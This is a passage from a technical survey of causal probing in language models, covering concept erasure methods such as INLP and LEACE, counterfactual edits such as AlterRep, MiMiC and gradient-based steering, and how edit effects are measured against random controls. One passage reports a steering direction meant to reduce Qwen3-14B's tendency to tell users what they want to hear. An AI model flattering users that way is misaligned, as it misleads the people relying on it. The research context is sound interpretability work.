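For comparison, a BERT-base vector has only 768 components. After so many projections, it is hard to tell which lost information caused a change in the model's output. After the two newer methods, probes still predict the first two properties slightly better than chance. This may be consistent with the theorem, which holds exactly only for the data used to compute the edit.

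### What linear removal leaves behind

A nonlinear probe can sometimes read a property even when the class means are equal. Suppose the subject is singular when two components of the representation have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and plural when the signs differ, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four vectors are equally common, both classes have the mean (0, 0). LEACE would change nothing because the means are already equal, but a small neural network could read the property perfectly.

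Nonlinear classifiers can also recover a removed property from real representations. After INLP, a linear classifier predicted gender from the GloVe vectors with 49.3% accuracy, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. After R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers exceeded 90%. Both papers therefore recommend passing the edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

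Causal probing often edits lower layers, and everything above them is nonlinear. In the example with the signs, an MLP part with two hidden units could compute

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

which is 2 for the singular vectors and 0 for the plural ones. One layer after the edit, a linear probe could decode the property again. Attention provides another route. If a researcher edits only the [MASK] vector, the vector for "boy" still encodes the subject's number, and the next layer can copy it back. These are possibilities that follow from how transformers compute, not measurements of how often recovery happens. But they make a null result ambiguous: if the output doesn't change, the model may have ignored the property or may have recovered it.

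*Concept scrubbing*, a procedure from *LEACE*, edits every layer. It fits LEACE at the first layer, runs the edited vectors through to the second, fits LEACE again there, and continues to the top. The edits can't all be computed on the unedited model, because an edit at one layer changes the representations that later layers produce. According to the paper, INLP does too much damage to be used this way, and the model's output would become gibberish. Scrubbing removes the property's linear encoding at every layer, but a layer could still read a nonlinear encoding before the next edit.

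### Nonlinear erasure and its price

Several methods also try to defeat nonlinear probes. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the R-LACE game to nonlinear features, which it defines through a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two vectors. However, *LEACE* notes that an edit fitted with one kernel protects poorly against probes that use another.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear probe with a small neural network. If f(h) is the network's score for the property, and ∇f is the gradient of that score, each step is

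h′ = h − f(h) ∇f / ‖∇f‖²

With a linear probe, the edit is the projection described at the start of this section. With a neural network probe, the edit deletes a direction that differs from one vector to the next.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, go back to a single projection but ask more of it. The two classes should have the same distribution afterwards, not just the same mean. To measure how far apart the distributions are, they use the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

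MMD² = average k within class 1 + average k within class 2 − 2 × average k between the classes

where k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²) is close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. In theory, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep, and gradient descent finds the projection. It worked better when LEACE had already removed the strong linear signal.

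They tested the method on the biographies, again with BERT. Neural networks served as probes for both gender and occupation.

| Edit | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Keep 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Keep 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Random baseline | 53.5% | 33.5% |

The edit had to delete 618 of 768 dimensions to prevent a neural network from predicting gender, and this lowered accuracy on occupation by 14.5 points. In the comparable experiment in *LEACE*, linear removal reduced accuracy by two points. Two older methods, which rewrite the vectors with a neural network instead of projecting them, did worse on the biographies but better on tweets, where the property was the writer's dialect. Saillenfest and Lemberger conclude that projections work less well when the encoding is strongly nonlinear.

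Losing 618 dimensions is a serious problem for causal probing, because a change in the output could then have almost any cause. A failed neural probe also does not prove that the information is gone, since a different network might succeed. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block all nonlinear probes without wider damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could encode a property like an encrypted message, which nobody can feasibly find or remove.

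### When two properties go together

All these methods rely on labelled examples, and properties are rarely independent in ordinary text. For example, the subject and the noun just before the verb agree in number in many sentences, though not in "the boy with the keys". Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a correlated property even when the target property is enough to predict the labels.

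Suppose the first component of a representation encodes the number of the subject and the second that of the neighbouring noun, with positive values for singular. The training set has three singular subjects, (1.6, 1.2), (4, −2) and (3, 1), and three plural ones with the signs reversed. A probe that uses only the first component, with w = (1, 0), classifies all six correctly. Its *margin*, the distance from its boundary to the closest examples, is 1.6. The probe w = (0.8, 0.6) also classifies all six correctly, and its margin is 2. Training methods that maximise the margin will choose the second probe, although using the neighbouring noun does not improve accuracy. Logistic regression on separable data approaches the same solution if training continues long enough without a penalty on the weights.

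The ideal probe uses only the target property. By the lemma, whenever the correlated property alone could also separate the few examples closest to this probe's boundary, the probe with the largest margin gives the correlated property some weight. The correlation doesn't have to hold anywhere else in the data.

The resulting edit turns (3, 1) into (0.6, −0.8), as in the example that opened this section. The first component is still positive, so the subject's number has not been removed, but the second component, which encodes the neighbouring noun's number, has changed from singular to plural. A model that uses only the neighbouring noun's number would now change its answer, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it uses the subject's number. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can shrink the whole representation to zero.

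For their experiments they needed models that were known to ignore the target property. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on three tasks:

- whether one sentence contradicts another, where the property to remove was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never";
- whether a tweet mentions another user, where it was the author's gender;
- whether a tweet is happy or sad, where it was the author's race.

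A fourth, artificial task was to detect number words in a sentence from the sum of its words' GloVe vectors, and the property to remove was sentence length. The classifier was trained only on examples with the same value for length, so that it would ignore the property. INLP was then applied using probes trained on other data, in which the property matched the task's answer in between 50% of examples (no correlation) and nearly all of them.

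A correct removal should not have affected these classifiers. But on the contradiction task, their accuracy fell to the level of guessing at every correlation above 50%. On the two Twitter tasks, it fell below 60%. On the artificial task, it always reached 50%, and did so sooner when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the artificial task with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing the length of a sentence shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points, although length had not affected the original classifier's output.

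Canby and colleagues object that such failures have been shown only where researchers fine-tune a model for a task, while causal probing studies what a pretrained model already uses. They add, correctly, that the critics tested only linear removal, not nonlinear edits or edits that set a property to a different value. Their first objection is only partly right. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa before the removal but kept the task classifier frozen during it, so retraining cannot explain the lost accuracy. The lemma is about how a probe learns from fixed representations, and it applies to a pretrained model whenever its conditions hold. These experiments do not show how often those conditions hold in pretrained models, or how much harm results.

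LEACE trains no probe, but it has the same problem, because the class means also differ in every property that correlates with the target. Suppose property Z correlates with property M, and an edit achieves linear guardedness for Z by making the means for its values equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that either the means for the values of M become equal too, so that M is no longer linearly decodable, or Z remains linearly decodable among examples with the same value of M.

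A small calculation shows how this happens. Let a representation be (z, m), where z is the number of the subject and m that of the neighbouring noun, with 1 for singular and −1 for plural. The two agree in 80% of sentences. The LEACE formula then gives (0, m − 0.6z):

| Subject | Neighbouring noun | Share of sentences | Before | After LEACE | After conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (0.6, 1) |
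| plural | singular | 10% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| singular | plural | 10% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) | (−0.6, −1) |
| plural | plural | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (−0.6, −1) |

After LEACE, singular and plural subjects have the same mean, so logistic regression can no longer predict the subject's number. But all four combinations still have different vectors, so a nonlinear probe could recover the number perfectly. Among sentences with a singular neighbour, even a cut-off at 1 would be enough. The edit has also changed the component that used to encode only the neighbouring noun.

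*Null It Out* had already warned that probes may fail to detect a property across a whole dataset but still detect it within a subgroup, such as the nurses among the biographies. In some of its experiments, each round of INLP trained its probe on a single profession. He and colleagues turn this idea into a formula with a conditional version of LEACE, which removes only the differences between classes that remain when the other property is held fixed. In the table, its output depends on the neighbouring noun alone. A probe could still predict the subject's number correctly in 80% of sentences, because it is correlated with the neighbouring noun's number. A test that requires every probe to fall to chance would therefore reject this edit, even though it removed exactly what it should have.

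So far the evidence for conditional LEACE comes from images. In one set of chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. Conditional LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE and made the tube little easier to detect. Conditional LEACE needs labels for both properties, so it doesn't protect against a correlated property that hasn't been labelled.

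## How is a property switched to a different value?

If an edit perfectly removed the subject's number from the [MASK] vector in "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the vector would encode a subject that is neither singular nor plural. English has no such nouns, so no real sentence shows what the edited vector should look like, as Canby and colleagues point out. Switching the subject's number does have a counterpart in real text, because the sentence can begin with "the boys" instead of "the boy".

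Switching a property's value can also show how a model uses that property. If removing the property makes BERT worse at choosing verbs, we learn only that some of the removed information mattered.

Turning edited vectors back into text shows the difference between removing a property and switching it. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) encoded short biographies as single vectors, edited the gender in each vector, and used a second network to turn the results back into biographies. Annotators then judged the person's gender. After a switch from female to male, they took 82% of the biographies to be about men, up from 3%. In the other direction, the share they took to be about women rose from 10% to 86%. LEACE, which was only supposed to remove gender, raised the share of women's biographies that read as being about men from 11% to 66%, and only 8% were unclear.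 The second network was trained on real biographies, which nearly always reveal a gender, so its output tended to as well. The later layers of a language model may respond similarly to a vector without grammatical number.

### Reflecting a vector across the probe's boundary

Take again h = (3, 1) and the probe w = (0.8, 0.6), whose score of 3 means "singular" with a probability of 95%. Subtracting 3w moved the vector to (0.6, −0.8), on the probe's boundary. Subtracting twice as much moves it to the other side:

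h′ = h − 2(w·h)w = (3, 1) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.8, −2.6)

The new score is 0.8 × (−1.8) + 0.6 × (−2.6) = −3, so the probe now predicts "plural" with a probability of 95%. The new vector is the mirror image of the old one across the boundary.

AlterRep, the method that Ravfogel and colleagues used to edit information about relative clauses in BERT, does this with several probes at once. It reuses the classifiers w₁, …, wₘ from INLP, which are at right angles to each other. Scaled to length 1, they split a representation into the part that INLP would keep, h_N, and one part for each classifier:

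h = h_N + Σ (wᵢ·h) wᵢ

AlterRep keeps h_N and gives all the other parts the sign of the desired value:

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ
h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

Every classifier then predicts the new value. The product of h⁻ with any classifier wⱼ is −α|wⱼ·h|, because the products of wⱼ with h_N and with all the other classifiers are zero. This is negative unless the original score, wⱼ·h, was exactly zero.

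The parameter α sets the strength. For a switch to plural in the example, it has these effects:

| α | Edited vector | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.36, −0.98) | −0.3 |
| 1 | (−1.8, −2.6) | −3 |
| 4 | (−9, −8) | −12 |

With α = 0, AlterRep is the same as INLP, and with α = 1 it is an exact reflection. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight classifiers and α = 4. Other values gave similar patterns, but at α = 8, and to a lesser degree at α = 6, BERT also made more errors on control sentences, where the property should not matter. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the edited vectors at these higher values may be *off-distribution*, meaning too different from the vectors BERT normally produces.

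The proof covers only the classifiers used for the edit, so it doesn't guarantee that the edit changed the right thing. In the example x = (s + n, n), where s is the property and n is unrelated to it, INLP's two directions are (1, −1) and (1, 1). The vector (4, 3), with s = 1 and n = 3, splits into 0.5 × (1, −1) and 3.5 × (1, 1). Setting s to −1 with α = 1 makes both parts negative, and their sum is (−4, −3). This vector encodes s = −1 as intended, but n has also changed from 3 to −3. The correct result, with n unchanged, would have been (2, 3).

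Well-chosen training sentences can reduce this risk. Ravfogel and colleagues paired sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The words "liked the book" are inside a relative clause only in the first, so the classifiers could not succeed by recognising particular words. All verbs were in the past tense, where "liked" has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the edit was less likely to also change information about grammatical number.

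Similar edits work for properties with numerical values. The smallest edit that changes a linear probe's reading by δ adds δw/‖w‖² to the representation. The reflection is the case δ = −6. For a probe with several outputs, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) replaces w/‖w‖² with a matrix called a pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest edit that changes all the outputs by the desired amounts.

### Shifting by the difference between class means

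A simpler edit needs no probe at all. To make a singular representation plural, subtract the mean of the singular examples and add the mean of the plural ones:

h′ = h − μ₁ + μ₀ = h − Δμ

In the example with s and n, Δμ is (2, 0), so the edit turns (4, 3) into (2, 3), which is exactly right.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is the smallest edit that gives the singular examples the same mean as the plural ones. The comparison covers all edits that multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant, and an edit's size is the average squared distance it moves the examples. The result holds because any edit that matches the means must move the singular examples by −Δμ on average. The average squared distance cannot be smaller than the squared length of that average movement, and the two are equal when every example moves by exactly −Δμ.

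The shift leaves the spread of the examples unchanged. If singular vectors vary less than plural ones, the edited vectors will still vary too little, and a nonlinear probe may be able to tell them from real plural vectors. Singh and colleagues therefore propose a second edit, MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals), which also matches the covariance. With a single component, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two classes, it is

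h′ = μ₀ + (σ₀/σ₁)(h − μ₁)

Suppose singular vectors have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and plural vectors have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. A singular vector at 3 is two standard deviations above its class mean. The simple shift moves it to −1, while MiMiC moves it to 0, which is two standard deviations above the plural mean. If both classes are normally distributed, the vectors edited by MiMiC have the same distribution as real plural vectors.

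Both edits also change whatever else differs between the two classes. In the earlier LEACE example, the subject and the neighbouring noun agreed in number in 80% of sentences, and a representation (z, m) encoded each one's number as 1 for singular or −1 for plural. The singular mean is (1, 0.6) and the plural mean is (−1, −0.6), so Δμ = (2, 1.2). For "the boy with the keys", the shift turns (1, −1) into (−1, −2.2), which encodes "keys" as more strongly plural than any real example. For "the boy with the key", it turns (1, 1) into (−1, −0.2), which encodes "key" as slightly plural.

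Avitan and colleagues found signs of this in the biographies they edited. When they switched the gender of a male lawyer in Florida, the new text used "Ms." and added family law to his practice areas. When they moved the vector further along the difference between the class means, the text also mentioned child custody. One example is weak evidence, especially since the conversion to text introduced errors such as wrong dates. But there was also some gender bias across the edited biographies, with more words about professions in those of men. An experiment on how a model uses gender could therefore be measuring the effect of profession.

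### Following a probe's gradient

AlterRep and the mean shift both depend on linear differences between the classes. Neither has a direction along which to move the representation if, as in an earlier example, a subject is singular when two components have the same sign and plural when the signs differ.

Gradient-based interventions can use any probe g that has a gradient, including a neural network. They look for an edited vector h′ for which the probe's error on the new value z′ is small:

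minimise L(g(h′), z′), starting from h′ = h

For the property defined by signs, a probe could use the score x₁x₂, which is positive for singular. At (1, 0.4), the gradient of this score is (0.4, 1). Subtracting half the gradient from the vector gives (0.8, −0.1), where the signs differ. At (−1, −0.4), the gradient is (−0.4, −1), and the same step gives (−0.8, 0.1). The edit moves the two vectors in opposite directions, and both become plural.

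*Under the Hood* took a single gradient step. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) repeated small steps until the probe's error had not improved for 5,000 updates in a row, with no limit on how far the representation could move. They called the results *counterfactual embeddings* and used them to study ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling". The missing verb is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, but "was" if "and" starts a new clause about the dog.

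The probes predicted the sentence's parse tree, a diagram of which words depend on which. One kind predicted the distance between two words in the tree, and another predicted each word's depth. Tucker and colleagues edited the representations in BERT-large towards one reading or the other. With a three-layer distance probe, edits towards the plural reading made plural verbs more likely, most consistently in layers 6 to 14 of 24. Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also predicted the trees well.

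With a probe for singular and plural, a method without a size limit may never settle. The loss for "plural" is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of "singular", and a lower score always reduces it further. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, therefore limited the edit, in order to reduce damage to other properties. No component may change by more than ε:

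|h′ⱼ − hⱼ| ≤ ε for every component j

To find edits within this limit, they borrowed two algorithms from research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier fail. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε in every component:

h′ = h − ε · sign(∇L)

For h = (3, 1) and w = (0.8, 0.6), the gradient of the loss is pw = 0.95 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.76, 0.57). Both components are positive, so the step subtracts ε = 0.1 from each component of h, giving (2.9, 0.9). The probe's score falls only from 3 to 2.86.

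With 768 components, the same limit allows a much larger effect. If a probe of length 1 gives every component a weight of the same size, about 0.036, then changing each component by 0.11 in the right direction lowers the score by 768 × 0.036 × 0.11, or about 3, enough to bring a score of 3 down to the boundary. A drawback of FGSM is that it changes nearly every component by the full ε, even those that hardly affect the probe.

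Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a component moves beyond the limit, PGD sets it back to the limit. Davies and colleagues used 40 steps of size ε/10. With the linear probe in the example, PGD reaches (2.9, 0.9) after ten steps and stays there, so it has no advantage over FGSM. With a neural network probe, the gradient can change direction between steps, and PGD can adjust to the change.

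Davies and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 after trying values from 0.01 to 0.3. Smaller limits changed BERT's predictions for only a few test sentences. At 0.3, even random changes did considerable damage.

The approach also works for models that generate text. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) trains a small network to recognise tones or debate styles from the last token's representation, then uses the network's gradient to edit the representations of all tokens. The loss rewards high logits for the desired styles and penalises high logits for the ones to avoid. A scaling factor sets the strength of the edit.

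### Fooling the probe

An edit that follows a probe's gradient moves the probe's prediction towards the new value, but it may not change the information that the model uses. Suppose that the first component of a representation encodes grammatical number, with 1 for singular and −1 for plural, and that the second is always 0 in real text. The probe's weight on the second component then has no effect on its accuracy. If that weight starts at 5 and training doesn't penalise large weights, it stays at 5.

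Suppose the trained probe has weights w = (2, 5). It scores the vector (1, 0) at 2, correctly classifying it as singular. The smallest edit that brings the score to −2 changes the vector to (0.72, −0.69). The probe now predicts "plural" as confidently as it predicted "singular" before, but the first component still clearly encodes "singular". If the model uses only the first component, its output will hardly change. If a later layer responds to the second component, the output may change for reasons unrelated to grammatical number.

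A penalty on the weights would have reduced the useless weight to zero. This fits the finding in *Pretty Linear Liars* that probes trained without regularisation, such as a weight penalty, favour directions the model does not use.

Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles an adversarial attack, but see two differences. First, an attack aims for a wrong answer, while each of their edits aimed for one of two valid readings of a sentence. A representation of the intended reading therefore probably exists, but the gradient may not lead to it. Second, they argue that an edit that changes only the probe's output is still informative, because it shows that the probe and the model rely on different features. This is correct, but such an edit doesn't show whether the model ignores the property or uses another encoding of it.

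*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer would be correct. It also tested whether edits based on a probe's weights, the difference between class means or a probe's gradient could raise the success rate. All of the edits changed the output, but none consistently improved it on new questions. The evaluations were small, and correctness is an unusual property to switch, because a representation may encode that an answer is likely to be wrong without containing the right one.

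A property can also be switched without a probe. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* takes the gradient from the model's own output layer, so the edit follows a direction that the model responds to. However, because the edit is designed to change the output, a change in the output is expected and is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the property.

### Dropout probes for duplicated information

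A probe can also miss the encoding the model uses because the representation contains the same information twice. In the earlier three-component example, flipping the unused copy of the subject's number left the output unchanged.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found signs of duplicated information in BERT-base. They split the 768 components of its word representations into two halves and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the parse tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for the first half, 2.6 for the second and 2.7 for both together, so most of the information in each half was also in the other.

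To solve this, the researchers trained the probe with dropout, which randomly hides components of the representation. If two components both encode the subject's number, with (1, 1) for singular and (−1, −1) for plural, the probe must work with either one alone, so it learns to weight them equally. Reflecting (1, 1) across this probe's boundary gives (−1, −1), which changes both copies. They turned dropout off when making the edits.

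Results from the new probes changed an earlier conclusion that a question-answering model might not use syntax. Tucker and colleagues reached that conclusion in 2021 because their edits to the representations of a BERT model trained to answer questions changed the probe's parse of the sentence as intended but had little effect on the answers. The 2022 study tested a smaller question-answering model with prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Edits made with ordinary probes again had small or noisy effects. Edits made with dropout probes had larger, more stable effects, in the direction expected from the edited parse. Dropout made the probes less accurate at parsing, so better parsing cannot explain the result.

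Edits towards the correct parse also improved the model's answers to 288 difficult questions, such as what was green in "the keys by the cabinet which was green". But with the highest dropout rates, pushing the probe's error very low made the answers worse. Tucker and colleagues suspect that these edited representations were off-distribution.

Dropout probes found little or no effect in two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. No edit on ambiguous sentences shifted more than 1% of the probability, though this test was not very sensitive because both models gave the same answer to every prompt. On a second set of prompts, edits towards the correct parse did not help either. One model was already right 99% of the time and could barely improve, but the other was right only half the time and had room to improve.

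Dropout probes reduce the risk of missing an encoding that the model uses, but they can increase the risk of changing other properties that are correlated with the target. For example, if the neighbouring noun usually has the same number as the subject, the probe can use the noun's number to predict the subject's whenever dropout hides the subject's encoding. The probe will then give weight to both encodings, and the edit will change both.

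### Comparing the methods

| Method | Linear or nonlinear | What the researcher must train or compute | What sets the strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear | INLP's series of linear probes | α and the number of probes | Changes unrelated properties along with the target |
| Mean shift | Linear | Two class means | The multiple of Δμ | Changes everything that differs on average between the classes |
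| MiMiC | Linear | Class means and covariances | Fixed, unless the researcher adds a further shift | Same as for the mean shift |
| Gradient descent without a size limit | Depends on the probe | A probe | The stopping rule | Fools the probe, or moves the vector off-distribution |
| FGSM | Depends on the probe | A probe | ε | Changes components that have little to do with the property |
| PGD | Depends on the probe | A probe | ε, with the size and number of steps | Fools the probe within the limit |
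| Gradient descent with a dropout probe | Nonlinear in the 2022 study | A probe with dropout | The target for the probe's error | Changes correlated properties |

The strength parameters have no common unit, so α = 4 in one method cannot be compared directly with ε = 0.1 in another. Sadeghi and Becker address a similar problem by measuring how much an edit disturbs the model on neutral sentences. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the edit, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. They compare edits in different directions at strengths that give the same small average divergence. They note that edits with equal divergence on neutral sentences may still disrupt a particular task by different amounts.

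## How is the effect on the model's behaviour measured?

The last step of causal probing compares the model's output before and after the edit. Researchers mostly use four measures, which can rank the same edits differently. Suppose BERT could choose among only four words to fill the mask in "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", and the original word was "locks". The table shows the four words' logits without an edit and after each of four invented edits.

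| Edit | "locks" | "lock" | "opens" | "open" | "locks" minus "lock" | Top word | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | "locks" | 0 |
| Number weakened | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | "locks" | 0.20 |
| Number switched | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | "lock" | 1.52 |
| All words levelled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | tie | 0.44 |
| Verb changed | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | "opens" | 1.01 |

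*Accuracy* is the share of test sentences in which the model's top word is the correct one. The *share of answers flipped* counts the sentences in which the edit changes the top word, or the choice between two given words. The logit difference compares two words directly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all words, with P for the probabilities before the edit and Q for those after it:

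KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

The edit that weakens number lowers the probability ratio of "locks" to "lock" from 7.4 to 1.5, but it doesn't change accuracy or the number of flips. The edit that changes the verb leaves the logit difference at 2, although it changes the top word and produces five times the KL divergence of the first edit.

### What each measure can miss

Accuracy and how often the answer flips depend on how close the model was to another answer. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and changed the activation of a single neuron. This lowered the log-odds of 17 against 15 in all eighteen prompts, by a median of 0.28. In one prompt, which they picked afterwards for closer study, the answer changed from 17 to 15. On a new prompt, the neuron still had an effect but the answer stayed at 17, so counting only flips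 would have missed the effect.

Probabilities change smoothly, but the size of the change also depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a word's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, or from 99% to 99.9%. In a more extreme example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), going from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in the logit. This can affect conclusions about where a model holds information. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject accounted for more of the effect when measured by probability than by logit difference.

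Logit differences avoid this problem, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust them most when measures disagree. But they warn that damage can look like success, because when a model strongly prefers one answer, anything that pushes its output towards uniform guessing also reduces the logit difference. In the table, making all words equally likely moves the logit difference from 2 to 0, halfway to the −2 of a successful switch. The scores of the individual words distinguish damage from a switch, because a switch raises "lock" relative to the other words.

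Averages can hide effects too. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that a change in logit difference can be positive or negative, whereas KL divergence is never negative. If an edit adds 2 to the logit difference in half the sentences and subtracts 2 in the other half, the average change is zero, but the average KL divergence is positive.

KL divergence has the opposite weakness, since it measures every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the property. It also gives little weight to improbable words. If two words have probabilities of 0.001% and 0.0001% and an edit swaps these probabilities, their logit difference changes by 4.6, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00002.

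### Comparing the edit with random ones

None of these measures shows whether an effect comes from the property or from general damage. The usual control for a removal intervention is to delete the same number of random directions.

The random-direction control is hard to interpret when many directions are deleted. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models to track how deeply brackets are nested, then deleted directions from a layer with 128 components and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that was lost. In a transformer, deleting 32 directions found by INLP removed 83% of this accuracy, while deleting 32 random directions removed 4%. With 100 directions, the losses were 93% and 59%. Jiang therefore compares models at 32 directions, where random deletion does little harm to most of them.

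Deleting as many random directions as probe directions may still be an unfair comparison, because representations vary little along most random directions, so deleting those changes the representations little. For single directions, Jiang added a stricter control, using only random directions along which the representations varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction. Deleting one of these never reduced the accuracy above chance by more than 0.4%.

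For edits that shift a representation, the corresponding control is a random shift of the same length. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used 72 altered prompts on which a model had failed, and moved a representation halfway towards the one from the unaltered prompt. This corrected 51.4% of the failures and raised the margin of the correct answer by 2.15. Random shifts, eight per prompt, corrected 2.8% and raised the margin by 0.01. Any edit should flip a few answers when some are close to a tie.

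Random edits can also disrupt a model's behaviour. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade text, random edits lowered the rating in all 20 runs of one test, while the mean-difference direction raised it. A researcher who measured only the size of the change could have mistaken this disruption for an effect of the property. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tried to switch the language in which models answer, and found that random edits alone made some larger Qwen models drift towards English. The chosen direction still worked better, but its effect has to be compared with that of the random edits.

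Equal length also doesn't guarantee equal strength. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain this with an approximation for small edits. If the edit adds c times a vector v of length 1, then

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output probabilities react to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for one direction and 0.04 for another, edits of equal length differ by a factor of 100 in their KL divergence. The second edit would have to be ten times as long to disturb the output equally. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted all edits to a KL divergence of about 0.1 on unrelated prompts, an approach similar to Sadeghi and Becker's.

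They then tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They had built it by averaging the differences between paired examples. It changed the logit contrast between the two answers by 4.23 on average. They compared this with three kinds of random direction, 320 of each:

| Random directions | 95% of effects were below | Directions with a larger effect than the real one | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real one |
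|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the whole space | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Drawn from the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| The real differences, each with a random sign | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The direction passed the first two comparisons but failed the third at the 1% level that the researchers had set in advance. It failed partly because the third control, which gives the paired differences random signs and averages them, can produce directions close to the real one. If the differences were all exactly parallel, the average would be a shorter vector along the same line, and rescaling it would restore the original direction or its opposite. In the experiment, the four random-sign directions that beat the real one all had a cosine above 0.8 with it, so failing this comparison doesn't show that the real direction is ineffective. The first comparison is fairly easy to pass, because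 random directions in a large space are almost at right angles to the real one.

Researchers can also separate specific effects from general damage by comparing cases where the property should matter with cases where it shouldn't. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. They deleted the directions that encode the number of characters since the last line break, and compared this with deleting a random subspace of the same dimension. Deleting the character-count directions greatly increased the model's prediction error only where the next token was a line break, whereas general damage would probably have affected other tokens too.

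### Checking that the output still makes sense

An edit can raise a model's score by changing the task it performs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether weakening the directions that distinguish languages in Qwen2.5-7B's representations would help it reason through school mathematics problems in eleven languages. They also checked whether the model answered in the language of the question.

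| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, full strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit that gave the highest accuracy performed worst of the three on the task as posed. Its gain may have come from switching to a language in which the model is better at mathematics. In a separate test without an edit, Punglia and colleagues left the problems in their original language but put the worked examples and the answer cue into English. Accuracy rose by 1.78 points, and the share of answers in the right language fell by 64.71 points.

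Longer outputs need more checks. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on OLMo-3.1-32B to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters. They then added or subtracted the probe's direction while the model wrote new stories. A second language model, which was not given information about which edit each story had received, labelled the events and recorded quality problems. At the two highest of six strengths, both adding and subtracting the direction changed the share of social events as intended, but quality fell somewhat.

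A story with no recognisable events counted as having 0% social events, so an edit that ruined the text would also have lowered the share. General damage is a less likely explanation for the increase in the share when the edit was made in the opposite direction. Jung and colleagues also tested a random direction as a control, but they used only one, which gives little idea of how much the effects of random directions vary.

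### Amnesic probing

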